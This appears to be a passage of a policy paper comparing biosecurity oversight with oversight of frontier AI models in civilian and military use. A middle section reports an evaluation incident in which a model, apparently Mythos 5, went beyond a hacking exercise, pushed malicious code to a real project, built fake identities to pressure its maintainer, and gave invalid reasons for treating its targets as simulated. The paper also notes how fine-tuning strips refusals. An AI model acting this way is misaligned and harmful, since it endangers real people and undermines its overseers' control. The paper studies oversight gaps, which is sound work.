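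### Rules that follow the pathogen

The select agent rules depend much less on who funds the work. They cover several dozen pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten human, animal or plant health. Anyone who wants to hold one must register, let the FBI check the people with access, keep records and accept inspections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian public health agency, runs the programme with the agriculture department. The July 2026 policy did not change these rules.

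If the virus is on the list, all three fictional laboratories have these duties, and the army cannot avoid them by calling its work defensive. In July 2019 the CDC, a civilian regulator, suspended work on listed pathogens at the army's main biodefence institute, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over problems that included how it decontaminated waste water. The CDC did not have to decide whether the research was good for national defence. The institute did not regain full approval until March 2020.

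Inspections can miss dangerous mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon found that staff at an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing they had killed the bacteria. The laboratory was registered, and inspectors had visited it.

The list is also a weakness, because a new pathogen, or an old one that nobody had thought dangerous, stays outside the rules until officials add it. The research policy no longer has a list, so it covers new agents, but it relies on scientists to predict what an experiment might produce.

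### Rules that follow a purchase

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders back to this experiment and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. Companies first checked orders voluntarily for sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2024, the government made screening a condition of federal research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

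The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

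These requirements are not yet in force, so the older ones still apply. Harvard Medical School gives NIH's deadlines as 13 July 2027 for buying DNA and 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines.

The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but it does not have to. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The table shows how the rules apply to the three laboratories.

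| Rule | University with federal grants | Company without federal money | Army laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 research policy, only partly in operation | Ban on the most dangerous federally funded work; annual reports on private work | Encouragement only | Same ban, with a faster review for urgent security work |
| Select agent rules, in force | Registration, vetting and inspection if the pathogen is on the list | The same | The same |
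| November 2026 DNA screening policy, from July 2027 | Must buy from certified suppliers | No duty | Probably the same as the university |

The company can therefore do a great deal unsupervised if its virus is not on the list. Criminal law still prohibits it from making a weapon, but prosecutors would normally step in only after something went wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

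Congress could close the purchasing gap fairly easily. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen its orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that making screening a condition of access to the US market could spread the practice abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour.

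### What counts as defence under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the main international law on military biology. Article I forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and quantity. US criminal law applies much the same test (Federal Register, 2014). Article I also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

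A purpose test makes sense because the drafters could not have listed every agent that someone might later discover or create, and a ban on all work with dangerous agents would have stopped vaccine research. But it means that the same vial can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The quantity helps a little, because a tonne of anthrax has no protective use, but a few grams could be for protection or for weapons.

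A hostile purpose makes work illegal under the convention, while a military purpose exempts a system from the AI Act. But in both cases, the state that knows the purpose also has a reason to describe it favourably.

The convention has no inspectorate to check such descriptions. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. States have agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work, but many do not send them and nobody verifies the rest. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

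Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The first argument is serious, because a weapons programme can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory and fit into a small building. Still, the rejection left outsiders with no agreed way to question a state's account of its own work.

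### The secret projects disclosed in 2001

Six weeks later, on 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret US biodefence projects:

- The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents.
- A Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and built a small germ factory, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It produced only harmless substitutes.
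- The Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to check whether the US vaccine still worked against it.

Officials said that all three projects were defensive and that government lawyers had approved them. Their argument was reasonable, since it is hard to defend against a weapon without knowing how it behaves, and none of the projects seems to have been a step towards an American arsenal.

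Critics, including former US arms control officials, objected most to the bomb. Article I permits protective work in its part on agents but does not repeat that permission in its part on weapons. The government essentially answered that a test device is not designed "for hostile purposes". The text can support either reading, and no court or inspector had the authority to choose between them.

The critics also asked how Washington would have reacted if Iran or Russia had secretly built such a bomb and called it defensive. Washington would not have accepted that claim without evidence. The United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations, so other governments first learned about them from a newspaper.

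AI poses the same difficulty for cyber defence. A security agency protecting a power grid may ask a frontier model to write working attack code and test it on a copy of the grid's software, and an agency planning an attack would ask for the same thing. An outsider with a complete record of the model's answers could not reliably tell the two agencies apart, and an official who knew the purpose could not easily prove it without revealing secrets.

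### The anthrax letters

Later that September, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick for many years. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

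The case therefore never went to trial. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove it. The FBI's explanation is still the official one, and US defence laboratories used the same strain. If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in modern US history came from inside the country's own biodefence programme.

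The institute's work had a legitimate purpose, but its anthrax was just as dangerous in the hands of one employee. Exempting defence work would have misjudged that risk even if nobody had abused the exemption.

Since 1996, the select agent rules had required a laboratory to register if it wanted to send or receive a listed pathogen, but not if it only kept one. In 2002, after the attacks, Congress extended the rules to possession. Even so, when the Fort Detrick institute counted its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

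### What should trigger a duty on AI developers?

The change from regulating shipment to regulating possession is probably the most useful precedent for AI. Most of the AI Act's duties on model makers begin with "placing on the market", which is a kind of transfer, so it is unclear whether they cover a new model that only the developer's staff use. A model kept in-house can still be stolen or misused by an employee, or cause an accident during testing. If the law followed the select agent rules, the duties would begin once a developer had a sufficiently dangerous model. The Act already does this in part, since a provider must notify the Commission of a very large model while it is still being trained.

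Regulating possession also works across both the civilian and national security domains. The select agent rules covered the university, the company and the army laboratory because they applied regardless of purpose or funding. A similar rule for AI would require the fictional provider to protect its model's parameters whether the copy was on its own servers or on a defence ministry's network, and it could place the same duty on the ministry. Humanitarian law and national intelligence law would still have to govern what the ministry may use the model for.

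The list carries over less well to AI models. Scientists can say quite a lot about the danger of a pathogen once an inspector has identified it, but an inspector who knows only that a file contains a language model with 400 billion parameters knows very little about its danger. Someone has to test the model, and the result can change when a user adds tools, finds a better prompt or fine-tunes it. A regulator would therefore need to test each important version repeatedly instead of registering it once.

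Computing thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to the lists used in earlier biology policy, but they are cruder. The July 2026 biology policy is a reason not to rely on thresholds alone, since its drafters replaced those lists with judgements about what an experiment might produce. The NSA's cyber benchmark similarly tests what frontier models can do.

Restricting AI would also burden far more people than restricting pathogens does. Fewer than 300 US organisations hold select agents and hardly anyone else has a use for them, whereas hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose models. Licensing every user would be absurd, so the duties would have to fall on whoever holds the model's parameters. That is practical when a few companies and agencies have copies, but unworkable once a developer lets anyone download the model.

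### Inspection and classified work

The CDC's suspension of the Fort Detrick institute weakens a common argument for broad security exemptions, that a civilian inspector cannot enter a military site without interfering in defence policy. CDC inspectors mainly examine containment, records, training and access, which they can do without seeing most of what makes a project secret.

An inspector of the ministry's AI system could do much the same. With the right clearance, the inspector could check who can copy the parameters and whether the logs work, then test the model on prepared questions without reading any of the analysts' prompts. This would narrow the testing gap but leave the inspection gap, because the inspector would not learn what the analysts did with the model's answers. The comparison is imperfect because a model's test results may be militarily valuable, unlike a finding that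 a waste-water system is broken.

The July 2026 policy also offers faster review as an alternative to exempting urgent security work. Its board must include people with expertise in biosafety, ethics and public health as well as national security, and intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to contribute information. This seems better than letting the project's own managers decide, and better than the US review of frontier models, which the NSA leads even though it is likely to use the models itself.

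Even a fast review would happen only if someone admitted that the project needed one. Researchers are the first to judge whether their own work is dangerous, and in a secret programme the people who might disagree with them may not know the work exists. The board's annual report must also omit anything that could compromise national security. A reviewer inside the government might now examine a programme like the three from 2001, but outsiders would be little better able to judge it than they were then.

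Biology is more open about ordinary accidents. Institutions that NIH supports must report significant accidents within 30 days and some exposures immediately. The public can request these reports. NIH also expects these institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes online. NIH (2026) is drafting replacement rules that would still apply only to institutions it supports. No comparable routine exists for accidents with AI models on classified networks.

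### Private developers

The dependence of biology oversight on federal funding would be a poor model for AI. A university that lost its federal life sciences money for five years might have to close laboratories, so the threat is strong. A frontier developer gets most of its money from investment and commercial sales. The government can refuse to buy its products, but the dispute over Claude showed that a company may accept that loss, and some developers may have no government sales to lose.

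AI executives seem to understand this problem in the DNA synthesis industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it. One good reason for such a law is that voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage against those that skip it. AI developers that spend time and money on testing before a release face the same disadvantage. Anthropic's response to the June export order suggests that some of the signatories might well accept a similar law for themselves.

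### Copying

Pathogens are harder to lock up than the comparison suggests. They multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny amount. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, counting flasks would not have revealed the theft, because taking a little from one flask doesn't change the count. Scientists can also use synthetic DNA to rebuild some viruses from published information.

But a thief who takes a pathogen still needs skill, equipment and time to use it, and can be infected along the way. Copying a model is much easier. If each of the fictional model's 400 billion parameters takes up two bytes, the whole model fills

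(4 × 10^11) × 2 = 8 × 10^11 bytes,

or 800 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in under two hours. The thief would need expensive hardware to run it but could rent that or pass the copy to someone who has it. The stolen model would work exactly as well as the original.

Developers can still borrow some of biology's precautions, such as vetting people with access, keeping logs and letting nobody handle the most dangerous material alone. These precautions matter more for models because recovery is harder. A laboratory that discovers a leak can isolate the people exposed and may be able to contain an outbreak, but a developer cannot delete the copies a thief has taken.

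A built-in refusal is weaker in an AI model than in a benchtop DNA synthesiser. A manufacturer can design the synthesiser to reject unapproved jobs, and a customer would have to tamper with the hardware to get around this. Someone who holds a model's parameters can often remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning, then share the altered version with anyone.

In biology, DNA screening provides a check after the model has been used. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI, specialised biological AI and DNA screening as separate parts of preventing a biological attack. Someone who designs a pathogen with a stolen model still has to make it, and a DNA supplier that screens orders may refuse theirs whichever model produced the design. A cyberattack needs no such purchase because the model's output is already the working tool. If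 the controls on the model fail, the next defence is the security of the hospital or power company under attack.

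## Which existing bodies can see both kinds of use?

The CDC can inspect a university's pathogens and an army's under the same rules. Nobody has that authority over AI models, though several public bodies have part of it. Some of them test models, while others inspect the security agencies that use them. Six tests help to show what each one lacks:

1. Does its legal mandate cover both civilian and national security use?
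2. Do its staff have security clearances?
3. Can it compel access, or does it have to ask?
4. Is it independent of the agencies that use the models?
5. Does it have to report to the public?
6. Does its authority reach across borders?

A body's mandate, security clearances and power to compel disclosure determine what it can find out. Its independence and public reporting affect whether others should believe its findings. Its international reach matters because most frontier developers are in one country and have customers in nearly every country.

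| Body | Mainly knows | Both domains | Cleared staff | Can compel access | Independent of users | Public reporting | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Model | No | Not for national secrets | Yes, to models on the EU market | Yes | A list of models, not test results | Yes, within the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model | Partly | Probably some | No | Partly | By choice | By agreement |
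| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Model | Partly | Some | No | Partly | By choice | By agreement |
| US National Security Agency | Both | For cyber risks | Yes | Not under the June order | No | No | Through allies |
| US inspectors general | Use | Partly | Yes | Agency records and contractors' documents | Partly | Yes, with secrets removed | Wherever the agency works |
| Intelligence committees, US and UK | Use | Partly | Yes | Stronger in the US | Yes | Yes, with secrets removed | No |
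| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Use | No | Yes | Yes, to agencies | Yes | Yes, with secrets removed | Only UK agencies' work abroad |
| Dutch review bodies | Use | No | Yes | Yes, to the two services | Yes | Yes, with secrets removed | Only Dutch services' work abroad |

### Bodies that know the model

The AI Office is the only body in the table with an express power to make a developer open a model for testing. Its scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The office is not a security user, so it easily passes the independence test. Its mandate covers the provider but not what a ministry does with the model. Some Commission officials have clearance for EU secrets, but this would not give them access to a member state's intelligence network. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require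 it to publish what its testers find. The office has about 40 people working on safety and would struggle to test every important model version.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the task of examining and testing new types of AI to inform later regulation. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it large for this field. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and notes that other countries' institutes use its testing software.

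AISI has no legal right to access any of these models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports from September that the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the government's safety assessment differs from theirs.

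AISI gets "partly" for its mandate because it studies dangers that matter to both civilian and security users, but has no remit to inspect how British agencies use AI. It is also only partly independent, because it belongs to the government and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency and a likely user of frontier models. AISI publishes a good deal but does not have to. In November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Burnham reading from the letter and promising to publish it that afternoon. This was a good outcome, but it depended on Burnham choosing to release the letter.

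The American counterpart, CAISI, is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as leading unclassified evaluations of commercial AI for national security risks, in coordination with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to NIST, however, the center's voluntary agreements from May also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part. Developers also frequently supply models with fewer safeguards or none. CAISSI is therefore one of the few civilian bodies that could sensibly test a defence ministry's version of a model, if the ministry and the provider let it. It does not examine what an agency does with a model afterwards.

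CAISI's independence is doubtful for a different reason from AISI's. NIST also gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it has a reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that would justify such regulation. CAISI is also short of money, with an operating budget that IFP, a Washington think tank, puts at $15 million, about a sixth of AISI's.

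In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Any such instruction did not stop all publication, as NIST has since posted notices on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, one of them released in August. These notices don't settle the question Budd raised, because a government may be much more willing to publish a Chinese model's weaknesses than an American one's.

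The National Security Agency comes closest to knowing both the model and its use, because it reviews new models and is likely to use them. It also sets security rules for the government's classified networks, and allied agencies share information with it. But it fails the independence test completely because it is a likely user. It also cannot demand a model under the June order, it has no duty to tell the public what it finds, and its budget and staff numbers are secret.

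### What the UK institute learned in July 2026

In July 2026, AISI learned about frontier models from a routine test, without using any legal power. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how seven models attempted a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it can do as a trusted partner, and had left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

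In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the runs caused harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

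Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of the 43 it took part in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35. The remaining five models had no such runs among their combined 44. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the model to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had the correct instructions, so the misconfiguration doesn't explain every case.

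AISI then reran the exercise in simulations to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent results.

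These findings matter to security customers because a ministry that asks for fewer refusals gets a model somewhat closer to the one AISI tested than to the one the public uses. The test also revealed behaviour that nobody had asked the model for, which the NSA's benchmark is not designed to measure. AISI discovered this by accident while measuring hacking ability, when its general security monitoring flagged some unusual data transfers.

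A regulator that could impose fines might not have learned more than AISI did. The developers had already agreed to let AISI remove the filters, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the company's own study of the same runs, which it published alongside AISI's. But AISI had no power to act on the result. It could not order a change to Mythos 5, and it had no right to ask which security agencies were using the model.

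### Who oversees the evaluator?

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour, and published its report on 4 August. That response was faster and franker than most government bodies manage. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

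Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented that summer's incidents, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI presumably knew much of that good practice, since it publishes its own guidelines on containing models during tests.

AISI has since investigated itself and said it would also ask METR, an independent evaluator, for a review, although the two were still working out its scope. Anthropic also studied what happened, and it helps to read both accounts, partly because a developer would rather blame the test and an evaluator would rather blame the model. Parliament has asked questions too. AISI appeared before a Commons committee in October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of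 Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

None of these is an inspection. AISI chose METR, Anthropic made the model, and MPs cannot examine a test network. AISI (2026) says it has since done extensive work on containment and monitoring, and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic adds that internet access is no longer standard in these tests. All of this is probably true, but outsiders mostly have to take AISI's word for it. AISI can run one of the world's most capable hacking models with the filters off, without being subject to anything like the select agent rules. The same is presumably true of the NSA, and the public would not hear about its tests.

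### Bodies that know the use

Each large US agency, including the Pentagon and the NSA, has an inspector general, an official who audits it from the inside. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives these officials access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from contractors. The Pentagon's inspector general could therefore find out how the Pentagon used a model and ask the provider for its test results. The mandate covers the agency's civilian work, such as hiring, as well as its security work, but does not extend to the provider's other customers.

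The main weakness of inspectors general is their limited independence. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year and publish much of their work, with secret material removed.

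In Congress, the two intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They have cleared staff and can issue subpoenas, including to companies. Other committees oversee the armed forces and the AI industry. Congress as a whole therefore has a mandate in both domains, which no other institution in the table has without qualification, but it divides the work among committees that guard their jurisdictions. It also has nobody to test models, so a committee could obtain the NSA's assessment of a model but would have trouble judging its quality.

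Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker. It has nine members from both Houses of Parliament and a small staff. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information from it, and it normally cannot examine ongoing operations. It sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove parts before publication.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior British judge, has much better access. The commissioner's office oversees how more than 600 public bodies use surveillance powers such as interception and hacking, and its judges must approve most warrants before they take effect. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires officials to give the commissioner any documents the commissioner requires and access to their systems. The prime minister must publish the commissioner's annual report, again with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

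The commissioner oversees surveillance, not AI. The commissioner could examine GCHQ's use of a model to sort intercepted messages, but would normally have no role if the army used the same model to pick targets abroad. The duty to provide information falls on officials and on companies that help carry out warrants, so a developer that only sold GCHQ a model might not have to give the commissioner any.

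The Netherlands divides the same work between two bodies. The TIB, a committee of three, must approve the most intrusive operations in advance. The CTIVD checks afterwards what the civilian and military intelligence services did. It has direct access to their systems and publishes its findings, except for secrets, which go in a separate annex. Dutch law requires the services to use trustworthy algorithmic models, so the CTIVD, unlike the British commissioner, has a legal reason to ask whether a model works, and not only whether the service had permission to use it.

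### Does any body know both?

The NSA can see both kinds of use, but it is mostly overseeing itself. Its inspector general has a right to see the agency's records of its model reviews and of its own use of models, and on paper could compare what the NSA's testers found with what its analysts do. Suppose the testers reported that the fictional provider's model invents evidence when a task is too hard, and the analysts were using it to choose surveillance targets. The inspector general is probably the only independent official in the United States with routine access to both facts.

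This falls well short of oversight in both domains. The NSA's inspector general sees only the NSA's use, not the CIA's or the army's, and only what the NSA's testers chose to test. The review covers cyber capabilities, so it might never reveal that the model invents evidence. A frank report could also end the official's career.

The intelligence overseers in Britain and the Netherlands might be able to learn about models without a new law. When a service runs a model on its own network, the overseer's right of access to the service's systems should include the model. Nothing obvious prevents the CTIVD from giving the model a few hundred prepared questions and counting the wrong answers. This would narrow the testing gap for the version the service uses, without requiring any power over the developer. The difficulty is finding the expertise, because designing such tests well is a specialist's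 job. The British commissioner has a panel of technology advisers and the TIB has a technical member, but these offices have only dozens of staff.

### Could they share what they know?

AISI has the specialists the commissioner lacks, and British law already lets the two share information. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, someone who gives the commissioner information for the commissioner's work does not breach a duty of confidence. AISI could therefore pass on a test result even if it had promised the developer secrecy, provided that the result was relevant to surveillance and that data protection law allowed the disclosure. The commissioner may also give information to any public authority, but must first consult a minister if doing so might harm national security.

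Such an exchange would be useful because the judges who approve warrants rely heavily on the reasons in the application. If an analyst used a model to help write those reasons, the judge should know that Järviniemi and colleagues found a leading model giving invalid justifications for its actions. That result is public, but the next one may not be, especially if it concerns a version that only GCHQ has. It is unclear whether AISI and the commissioner have discussed this.

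The law is less favourable in the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, but it has no similar clause for intelligence overseers such as the CTIVD. Most of what the CTIVD learns inside a Dutch service is a state secret, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Office could still alert the CTIVD to a problem with a model by publishing a general warning. The CTIVD could also publish warnings for the AI Office, if it could describe a fault without revealing the operation in which the fault appeared.

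In the United States, CAISI convenes a task force of national security experts from several agencies, who give it feedback on its evaluations, according to NIST. This is probably the best channel anywhere between civilian testers and security users. But the security users decide what to share, and no inspector general or congressional committee appears to be on the task force.

Sharing across borders is hardest for the bodies that know how a model is used. Testers cooperate fairly easily, as AISI and CAISI have done. Intelligence agencies also share a great deal with their allies, but their overseers generally cannot share with their foreign counterparts. In 2018 the CTIVD and four other European overseers investigated the same exchanges of data between their countries' services, then warned of this problem in a joint statement. Each could examine only its own country's side of the exchanges,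 and secrecy rules prevented them from discussing the details with one another. If two allied services jointly ran a frontier model, their overseers would have the same problem.

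## Would the proposed institutions close the gap?

Most of the institutions that American politicians, companies and think tanks proposed in 2026 would strengthen the checks on developers. A few would also cover the version of a model that a defence ministry uses. Hardly any would let someone outside the security agencies examine how those agencies use it. The most useful precedent for that kind of oversight is the independent safety board set up for the US nuclear weapons programme in 1988.

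### Bills that stop at the developer

In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They also want models examined before companies use them in-house. Several bills propose similar measures. The FRONTIER Act would license outside experts to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Fortune (2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, Tech Policy Press reports. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants the federal government to have a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal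 testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Some draft bills would let the government stop a model. A September draft in the Senate would do this and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could be a net loss for the regulation of military use, because New York's law gives a developer the same duties whoever its customer is, and a federal replacement might not. Anthropic's own draft bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The threshold would be high, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

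All of these proposals mainly bind companies. An audit of the fictional provider would certainly cover its public chatbot. Coverage of the ministry's version would depend on details of the law's wording, such as whether it counts delivery to a classified network as a release. An auditor without clearance could still test a copy on the provider's premises before delivery. This would reveal much of what matters about the model, but nothing about how the ministry uses it.

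A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The provider could shut down its public chatbot, which runs on its own servers, but not a copy that the ministry holds, just as Anthropic cannot switch off Claude Gov. Homeland Security would need authority over the Pentagon, not just over companies, to have that copy shut down.

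It also matters who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, and would find it easier to get security clearances.

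### A hazard scale and examiners inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further into military use than any of these bills. The news outlet NOTUS linked to it in a newsletter on 17 November 2026, but the document lists no author or organisation. It reads like a policy paper from a congressional office or a campaign, though that is only a guess. The plan's political support is hard to judge without knowing who wrote it.

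The framework would start with a common hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels.

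Like the select agent rules for pathogens, a scale like this would apply regardless of who the customer is. The ministry's version, which refuses fewer requests, should get at least the same level as the public one. But the scale would protect that version only if the ministry also had to follow the required safeguards, and the framework mostly addresses companies.

Federal examiners would then work permanently inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would see route (c), the in-house version, from the beginning. They could watch the provider remove refusals for the ministry if it did so on its own premises. At least one large developer might accept this arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive has called for independent evaluators inside frontier companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700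 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

Examiners who spend years inside a company may start to see things its way. In a well-known case from US banking, Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and disputed her account. Nuclear regulators try to limit the problem by posting at least two inspectors to each power plant and moving them after seven years at most. Rotation would help less in AI, because an examiner's most likely next employer is one of a handful of developers.

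The framework's third part would treat AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions like a new weapon, requiring documentation of its risks and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents, and could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid a serious risk.

This would narrow the testing gap for the ministry's version, if the testers were really independent. The Pentagon already has an independent office for testing weapons, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. The framework also does little about an agency that reads a frank risk assessment and uses the model anyway, because the penalties are for companies.

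A bipartisan Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand has a similar weakness. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to contractors whose AI deals with the Pentagon are worth at least $100 million. Those contractors would have to report who has access to a model's parameters, and any past evasions of safeguards or unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of the parameters and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

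These would be some of the most detailed reporting duties in any US law on AI, and the Pentagon would learn a great deal about the models it uses. But the Pentagon is also the companies' customer, so a developer that reports a fault might lose its contract, and an official who likes the model may not want to act on the report. As Vincent describes it, the bill would not make the Pentagon tell civilians about faults its own staff discovered.

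### Who should run the secret tests?

The NSA's review of new models already produces secret findings. Tech Policy Press contrasts this review with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine.

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu tries to fix this without ending the secrecy. At present the NSA's director helps write the benchmark and also decides which models exceed it. Under Liu's plan, the same agencies would write the benchmark, but the Pentagon would hire federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run the tests. A centre would explain its methods and report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined, and the director would then decide.

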